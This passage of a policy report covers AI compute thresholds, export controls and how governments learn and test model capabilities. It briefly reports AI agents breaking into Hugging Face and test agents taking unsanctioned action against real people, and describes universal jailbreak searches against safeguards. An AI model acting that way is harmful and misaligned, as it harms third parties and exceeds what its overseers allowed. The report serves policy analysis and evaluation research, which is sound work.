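GAO returned to the subject in 2002 with *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*, this time objecting that the president's report to Congress had focused on availability and left out the effect on security. Raising the threshold would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build, and the government couldn't monitor how buyers used many of the computers already exported.

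The thresholds may have been right despite GAO's criticism, since commodity processors were improving fast and it would have made little sense to control machines that any office could buy. But the criticism does show that even when a threshold is easy to measure, most of the evidence needed to set it is hard to get. A manufacturer can calculate a computer's MTOPS in an afternoon, but whoever sets the threshold has to know what rivals sell, who can buy it and what the buyers would do with it.

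The measure itself also failed eventually. Engineers learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster that worked as one fast machine, so a buyer could exceed the limit by combining computers that were each below it. In a December 2000 report, GAO called the system ineffective because it rated computers one at a time. BIS replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed in 2006.

### Reporting at 10^26 operations

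Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models by what they might be able to do, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. Nobody could apply that definition to a model that did not exist yet, so until Commerce worked out a better test, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

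For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models, evidently because the same amount of computing could be harmless in one field and alarming in another.

Companies over the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety testing. The compute count only triggered the report, which was supposed to contain the evidence about capability. In September 2024, BIS proposed that companies notify it each quarter if they were training such a model or planned to do so within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

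President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule. That left developers with no general duty to tell the government in advance about a large training run.

### ECCN 4E091

A week before that, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had used the same number for a much stricter rule. It added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain and Japan, would be exempt if they stored the weights securely, and BIS would deny most other applications by default. The entry also covered models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

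BIS gave two reasons for putting the line at 10^26. The first was again foreign availability. Models below the line were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would not work. The second was that government experts agreed the next generation of models, above the line, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. This was a forecast, because there were hardly any models above the line to examine. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a law firm's summary, says BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria.

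Published weights were exempt, however much computing had gone into them. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers depended on them, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the entry largely symbolic, because every open-weight model qualified automatically. That is a slight overstatement, as the entry would still have covered the models that BIS considered strongest. Oddly, though, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a Brazilian firm with a well-guarded data centre, but not to put the same weights on the internet for everyone.

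A further exemption did depend on capability. A closed model was exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced open model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. Officials could test the open model without permission, and the threshold would rise automatically as open models improved, whereas changing the supercomputer thresholds had required a presidential decision each time. Exporters could classify their own models, relying on published guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

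The number of operations needed to match the open model depends on who does the training. BIS acknowledged this when it wrote that open models lagged because closed developers had private algorithmic advances that gave them more capability from the same computing. A closed model could therefore use fewer operations than the threshold set by the open model and still be better than that model.

### Counting the operations in one model

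Engineers estimate training compute for a standard language model with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how the weights should change. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

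Take a dense model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model using 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10 per cent below the threshold, so it can export the weights without a licence. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and solve hard problems, which takes 20 per cent more computing. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 operations and the weights need a licence, because 4E091 counted later training towards the total.

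The developer has both numbers in its logs. An outsider usually has neither, but could try to estimate the total from the hardware. A current-generation training chip of early 2025 could do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, though a training run uses only part of that. If a cloud provider knows from its records that 30,000 such chips ran for 87 days, it can calculate a total of about 7.9 × 10^25 operations at 35 per cent of peak, or about 1.01 × 10^26 at 45 per cent. Both rates are plausible, so the provider would know the size of the run fairly well but not whether its customer had exceeded the threshold.

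How training compute is defined can matter as much as how it is measured. BIS excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data" from the count. In much of today's later training, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. A developer could argue that producing these attempts counts as collecting data. If half of the extra 20 per cent was used to produce them, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^25 and the licence requirement would no longer apply. BIS might well have rejected this argument, but it would first have had to learn about the attempts from the developer.

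BIS also wanted users of published weights to be able to adapt them, so its explanation of the rule allowed further training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the figure for matching the best open model, whichever was higher. If the developer in the example had published its model at 9 × 10^25 operations, anyone could have added the same 20 per cent, kept the result private and exported it without a licence. Mondaq gives a smaller allowance of 10^25 operations or 10 per cent, under which the adapted model would probably have needed a licence.

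An official could settle all of this by auditing the developer's logs and code, but the entry didn't provide for routine audits. Like most of the control list, it relied on exporters to classify their products honestly.

### How well training compute tracks capability

Even with an exact count of the operations used to train a model, officials would still need to work out what it implied about the model's capability, which is hard because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model equal to one that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 by November 2026. The paper's range for the halving time,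 five to 14 months, gives a figure between about 5 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^25, still well below the 10^26 line. The paper measured how well models predict text, and skill at finding software flaws may improve faster or slower than that.

Officials had to keep raising the limit for supercomputers to avoid controlling ordinary machines. A fixed limit on training compute has the opposite problem, because as algorithms improve it gradually lets through models as capable as those it was meant to stop. The number of models above the limit also grows as companies spend more on training. Officials could lower the limit to keep up with better algorithms, but they would then catch many inefficient models that pose no particular danger.

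A company's weaker model can use more training compute than its stronger one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year and was generally weaker. OpenAI has published neither figure, so this is an outside estimate. If it is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have controlled only the weaker model. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra reasoning training on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run. Epoch also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. If so, compute is still a fair guide to the general trend in capability, though it is a poor way to rank two models released a few months apart.

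Training compute doesn't include the computing done when a model is used. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that its o1 model scored better on competition mathematics the longer it worked on each problem. Training compute is fixed when training ends, but a well-funded user can keep paying for more computing on a hard task, run many copies at once and pick the best answer. A military intelligence service with stolen weights and plenty of chips could get more out of the model than the developer's ordinary customers do.

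Training compute can also understate the ability of a distilled model, because a student model can gain some of a teacher model's ability without repeating the teacher's training. The operations used to train the teacher would not obviously count towards the student's total.

A training-compute threshold also cannot distinguish between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they share their weights and therefore have the same training compute. Treating them alike makes sense if the danger is theft of the weights, but it does not help an official decide which of the two a foreign customer should be able to use online.

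### Why regulators might count compute anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. Its main advantage is that regulators can use it before there is a model whose capabilities they can test. A developer sets a computing budget before training starts, as BIS also pointed out, so a regulator can learn that a large model is coming while there is still time to prepare tests.

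Compute is also hard to game by a wide margin. To report a much lower number honestly, a developer has to train a smaller model or use less data, which usually makes the model worse if its methods stay the same. It can shave off a few per cent to stay under the threshold, as in the worked example, but a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is hardly different from one just above the threshold. To lie about a very large run, the company would have to hide it from its cloud provider and many of its employees. Hardware records are too imprecise to settle a close case, but they would expose a developer that reported a tenth of the true figure.

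The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to reduce risk as intended.

Whether training compute is a good enough stand-in for capability probably depends on what happens to a company that crosses the threshold. Under the 2023 order, the company had to file a report. If its model turned out to be harmless, it had wasted some staff time, and officials had learned something about the state of the field. Under 4E091, the company needed permission to send its weights to firms from much of the world, while a more efficient rival could send the weights of an equally dangerous model without it. The proxy's errors are tolerable in a reporting rule but rather serious in an export control. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26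 operations, to identify which developers have to publish safety information and report incidents, which is closer to the use that Heim and Koessler recommend.

### The end of 4E091

Companies never had to comply with the entry, because the Commerce Department abandoned the whole diffusion framework in the week of the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline. The department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The complaints ABC News describes, from chipmakers and countries in the framework's lower tiers, were about access to chips, so they aren't evidence for or against 10^26 operations as a measure of a dangerous model.

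The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months while BIS declined to enforce it, so it was still there when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. In 2025 BIS had deliberately restricted where the weights could be stored but put no new restrictions on access over the internet, so that customers abroad could keep using the best American models. It had also exempted foreign employees of American companies from the licence requirement for deemed exports of weights. Lutnick's letter restricted both groups, so the text would not have given him what he wanted.

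BIS formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, together with the provision covering models trained abroad, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. In the new rule, BIS describes the old framework as one that "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*). BIS still counts computing power, but it now counts the chips that a data centre makes available to Chinese companies and certain others. It did not replace the entry with another measure of a model, so developers have no published number to check whether their next model will need a licence.

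## How do officials learn what a model can do?

BIS licenses exports but does not test AI models, so its officials rely on what developers publish, what other agencies have found, and what people choose to tell them. Much of this information reaches them only because a company agreed to share it, and much of the rest arrives after the model is on sale.

### What developers publish

The system card is the easiest source for officials to obtain. The developer decides what to test and what to include, and usually publishes the card on the day of release. An official who relies only on the card therefore usually learns about a hosted model at the same time as its customers, and about an open-weight model too late to stop the export. However, a card can contain results that outsiders could not get from the public product, such as Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

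Developers also assign risk levels to their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic introduced a numbered series of AI Safety Levels in 2023. Each company devised its scale to decide which safeguards its own models need, so officials cannot rank models from different companies by comparing their levels. The companies can also change their frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

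In September 2026 six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, promising the White House that outsiders would check some of this work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the main terms: each company monitors its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, has an internal team check the monitoring, and hires an external auditor. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

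An auditor working inside the company could learn much more about a model than someone reading its system card. But according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), audit reports under the accord go to a committee of the company's own board. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, so officials may learn little from the audits unless a company chooses to share the reports.

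### Testing agreements in Washington and London

CAISI gets its information earlier and can check it. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five. The new agreements also cover assessments after release, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. These later assessments are useful because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model for months after its release.

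The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can hold back a model, or supply it without the information testers need to bring out its full capabilities. CAISI also had no permanent basis in law when it signed them. Lawmakers had drafted bills to provide one, but none had passed.

CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. In November the head of its parent institute was still filling in as director, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. A single hard cyber benchmark built from unpublished software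 flaws could use up a large part of that sum at the prices the head of EquiStamp quoted.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that it had been told to stop. Export officials can presumably still get the results from inside the Commerce Department, but rival developers and independent researchers no longer can. These outsiders are best placed to point out that a test was badly designed or that an older model gets the same score.

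Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. Both could happen. Reporting more directly to senior officials would help when Commerce has to decide about a model within a few days, but it would also give those officials more reason to doubt a convenient result.

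UK AISI also relies on voluntary access and has no statutory power to demand a model, but its access can be very good. In April 2026, when Anthropic was still withholding its earlier model Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, the NSA's British counterparts said they could use it through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Access within the US government was patchier that month. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main agency helping civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, did not. One company's decision about whom to trust had left CISA with less information than a foreign government.

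### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make this less haphazard. As printed in the Federal Register, it gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for access to models. They had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST. This gives NIST, CAISI's parent institute, a role, but the order does not name BIS, the agency that would have to turn a worrying result into an export control.

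The benchmarking process measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others before setting the threshold for a covered frontier model. Lawyers and journalists generally take this to mean that the NSA director also decides which models are over the threshold.

Developers cannot opt out of designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, as saying, "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about the designation, but the NSA needs access to a model to test it. The order gives the NSA no power to demand access, so before release it depends on the developer or on an agency with a testing agreement. After release, it can open an ordinary account and test the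 version with safeguards on. Without the developer's consent, the NSA may therefore know too little about a model to designate it accurately.

The process does not cover biological or chemical weapons, or models that act against their developers' intentions. A model that greatly helped people make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks, so officials might still learn about such a model through CAISI's agreements, but the order's 30-day period would not apply.

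The framework is supposed to let a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This period can fall well before the public release, though it is often described as a pre-release review. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, officials could start testing on 30 January, three months before the public release. The order doesn't guarantee that they can continue after 1 March.

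A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026). Thirty days is long enough to run a prepared set of tests but rather short for elicitation, which takes many rounds of trial and error. The May draft also left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. Spy agencies and Commerce were then arguing over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. The signed order gave the NSA the decision and made Commerce one of the advisers.

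Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive a covered model early. The stated purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Partners could provide useful evidence because they would run the model on real systems and see which flaws it found. But early access is commercially valuable. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the arrangement could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon.

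The section ends with a clause that it must not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction. It was a political contradiction, but whether it was a legal one is less clear. The clause concerns only what that section authorises. The order's general provisions preserve any power an agency has under other laws, and Lutnick relied on export law. A developer could easily have mistaken the clause for a promise that no licence would ever be required.

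### A framework that few people have read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to UK AISI.

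The government has also not made clear which companies have joined. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, the National Cyber Director urged the world to adopt American open-source AI.

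Excluding open models from testing before release is convenient for small developers, who would struggle to delay a release for a month. But it seems backwards as a way to gather evidence. Testing before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret apply much less to describing who may join the programme and how a company's data is handled. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked for the framework to be published. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A large company that has read the rules can prepare for the government's tests more easily than a small one that has to guess the rules.

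People disagree about how voluntary the programme is. The best evidence of pressure comes from before the framework was finished. On 26 June, two weeks after the order on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI never said it acted out of fear of controls, and it may have had other reasons, such as its government contracts. But it did change a planned launch at the government's request, and a company willing to do that will probably answer most of the government's questions too.

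### Laws that require an answer

The European Commission has the clearest powers to demand information. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the old American reporting rule. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the developer may have to report a large training run before the model exists.

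The developer also has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. The documentation covers the number of parameters, the training compute and the results of adversarial testing, including figures that Anthropic and others don't publish. If this is not enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation, with access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

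Several American developers have gone a little further by signing a code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the European market. Meta refused to sign. The Act applies mainly to models on that market, so it usually won't cover a version that a company uses only for its own research in California. The Act also leaves national security to the EU's member states, whose authorities issue most export licences. The Commission could therefore know a great deal about a model but have no part in deciding whether someone may export it.

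American states have narrower powers. Besides the summaries on internal use, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and it penalises false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm. If someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and nobody used it to hurt anyone, Anthropic would probably not have to report it.

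New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive them. Neither New York nor California runs a laboratory that could repeat a developer's tests. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it must first consider trade secrets and security.

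Federal officials have some power to compel answers, though not through the June order. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, to require executives to testify and produce documents in an investigation of several leading AI companies. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it might obtain internal emails about a model's weaknesses that no testing agreement would produce. Those emails would reach BIS late, if at all. Commerce can also subpoena records and testimony to enforce ECRA. Once it has imposed a licence requirement, a company that wants a licence has a strong reason to cooperate, so the government gets its best answers after it has already decided to control the model.

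### Rivals, researchers and people who were attacked

Some information comes from people with no official role. Amazon, whose researchers found the technique that led to the June order, sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also develops its own. A rival has the skill and money to find flaws, but it also has a reason to choose tests that make the developer's model look bad. It can take the result straight to an official without telling the developer or publishing the method. Officials therefore need someone to repeat the test on the rival's own model as well.

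Independent researchers have less to gain from the outcome, but they can usually test only the public version, with its safeguards on and under the developer's terms of use. Professional evaluation firms sometimes get better access, but the Associated Press points out that the developer grants it and can limit their work or stop inviting them. Employees know more than either group. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and according to the Associated Press, the White House made a series of changes to its AI policy after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning. Such warnings can get the attention of top officials even if they include no test results.

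Victims sometimes learn of an attack by AI models before the models' developer does. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. If an official had asked OpenAI during those four days whether its models had attacked anyone, the company could have given a wrong answer without meaning to mislead.

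### Intelligence

One way intelligence agencies learn about a model is by watching foreign governments and criminals. This can show who is trying to steal weights, which models hackers prefer and whether a jailbreak is already in use. But American rules restrict spying on American companies, so this method reveals much more about a model's foreign users than about the model. The information also arrives irregularly, so an agency may learn of a theft within hours, a year later or never.

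Officials can also learn about a model by using it. The NSA was already using Mythos in April 2026, according to Axios, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. Months of daily use by skilled hackers can reveal abilities that a benchmark misses, just as Anthropic's staff learned about Mythos 5 from their own work. But using the models also makes the NSA a customer with an interest in getting the most powerful ones early, while it is also the agency that decides which ones are dangerous. These roles don't necessarily conflict, but nobody outside the classified process can check whether they do.

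Intelligence officials gained further influence on 4 October, when Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027. Under its charter, it is also meant to review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing powers, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain primarily responsible for managing risk.

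Clayton's job is reportedly to coordinate agencies and write the report. The NSA director still sets the threshold, and Commerce still issues the licences. Clayton can bring together the people who hold the intelligence and those who run the tests. The task force's other leaders are the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office, so it may have trouble giving the details of export licensing much attention.

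### Washington, London and Brussels

American officials collectively have access to the most information. They have intelligence, a classified benchmark, models with the safeguards turned off and a national security agency that uses the models every day. But they struggle to get this information to BIS in time. They can also get cooperation that the law doesn't require, because developers want government contracts and fear another letter.

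British officials have a well-funded testing body that links them to their intelligence services. But they can compel very little, and their access depends on American companies and increasingly on the American government. As written, the June order's licence requirement covered UK AISI's British staff, who might have needed permission from the US Commerce Department to keep testing the two models.

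On paper, the Commission can compel the most from developers, but it has had enforcement powers only since August and has no intelligence service of its own. An American export control could also limit its access, since a developer might tell the AI Office that it was willing to provide access but Commerce had forbidden it. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American order settles which government the company should obey.

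| Channel | When it opens | Depth of access | Can officials compel it? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk levels | Usually on release day | Results the developer selects, some with safeguards off | Not federally; California requires a report on release | Low: the developer tests and writes |
| CAISI agreements | Before and after release | Often models with reduced or no safeguards | No | Independent of developers; critics fear White House influence |
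| UK AISI agreements | Before and after release | Non-public models and safeguard systems | No | Independent of developers, but relies on their goodwill |
| EO 14409 framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Covered models; cyber capabilities only; no open weights | Designation yes, access no | Independent of developers, but the NSA also uses the models |
| California and New York laws | On release, after incidents and, in California, quarterly for internal use | Summaries and incident reports, without the model | Yes, within narrow definitions | Low: developers write the reports |
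| EU AI Act | From notification, possibly before training ends | Documents, then the model and its source code | Yes, with fines | High if the Commission runs the tests |
| FTC investigation and Commerce subpoenas | Usually after a problem or a control | Testimony and internal records | Yes | High, though the records are the company's own |
| Rivals and outside researchers | Any time, mostly after release | Usually the public version with safeguards on | Rarely | Varies: rivals have an interest in the result |
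| Intelligence | Any time, unpredictably | Foreign users and thieves; some direct use of models | Not from developers | Independent of developers, but outsiders can't check it |

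## How much can a capability test prove?

Export officials often receive a cyber test result as a single number, such as the share of tasks a model completed. The testers chose the tasks, the tools the model could use, when to stop and what counted as cheating, and different choices could have produced a very different number. A model that breaks into a test network by legitimate means has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have worked out how to get it to succeed.

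### Scores as lower bounds

For this reason, officials should usually read a score for a dangerous capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. How far the model's real ability exceeds the score depends largely on how well the testers elicited that ability.

A model's score on a capability test depends heavily on the tools it is given. A language model only produces text, so to test its hacking ability, engineers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how two weeks of work on a better scaffold raised one leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. A foreign intelligence service could spend much longer improving a scaffold, so a test may understate what it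 could do with the model.

The computing budget matters even more for recent models. Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model can process. They often report the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the 80 per cent time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

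A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI, a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long attack gets the same score as one that could not start it.

More tokens don't raise scores on every test. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, probably because it had no way to check its own answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off in models of every release period, but that newer models level off at larger budgets. An official should therefore ask for scores at several budgets. If scores are still rising at the highest budget, the model can probably do more than the test found. If they have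 levelled off, the top score is a fair estimate of what the model can do with that scaffold.

A test can also be too easy to find a model's limit. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that only six of the institute's narrow cyber tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The institute keeps the cap low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the new ones can do.

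### Safeguards and the search for jailbreaks

To measure a model's underlying capability, UK AISI switches off the developer's cyber classifiers and may give the model internet access, which a human attacker would have. The results indicate what someone who stole the weights could do with the model, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. Realistic tests are also riskier to run. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests took what AISI calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

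To find out what a customer could do, testers leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. Failing to defeat them is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than succeeding. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In one comparison on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system, using a flaw that was already public. Breaking the second system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. If the testers had given up on the second system after six hours, they would have reported finding no universal jailbreak.

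An official also cannot turn the number of hours testers spent failing to break a system into a probability that no jailbreak exists. That calculation requires each hour to be a random draw from all possible attacks, and testers tend to try the methods they know. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers who had attacked a system by hand before then could not have known whether it would withstand this technique.

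Anthropic's report that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence that one is hard to find. This is useful to know because most criminals have neither the skill nor the patience for such a search, though a state has both. Officials also need to know which requests the testers tried, since UK AISI has often found safeguards much easier to break outside biology.

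### A network attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known cyber test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, and no model had finished with fewer than 30 million. The network has no defenders, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

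In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in three of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a snapshot from later in the model's development) had finished in six of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of 10. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished twice as often as the earlier one, but with only 10 attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference.

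| Model | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Each interval covers the true success rates that are compatible with the test result. Suppose a model finishes three of 10 attempts. If its true rate were 6.7 per cent, it would finish three or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and a lower rate would make that even less likely. If its true rate were 65.2 per cent, it would finish three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval therefore runs from 6.7 to 65.2 per cent.

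Fisher's exact test compares two results directly. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview finished nine of their 20 attempts between them. Those nine successes could be spread across the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and the earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer in 31,060 of them, or 18.5 per cent. Splits that favour the earlier checkpoint at least as strongly account for another 18.5 per cent, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap this large or larger would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons.

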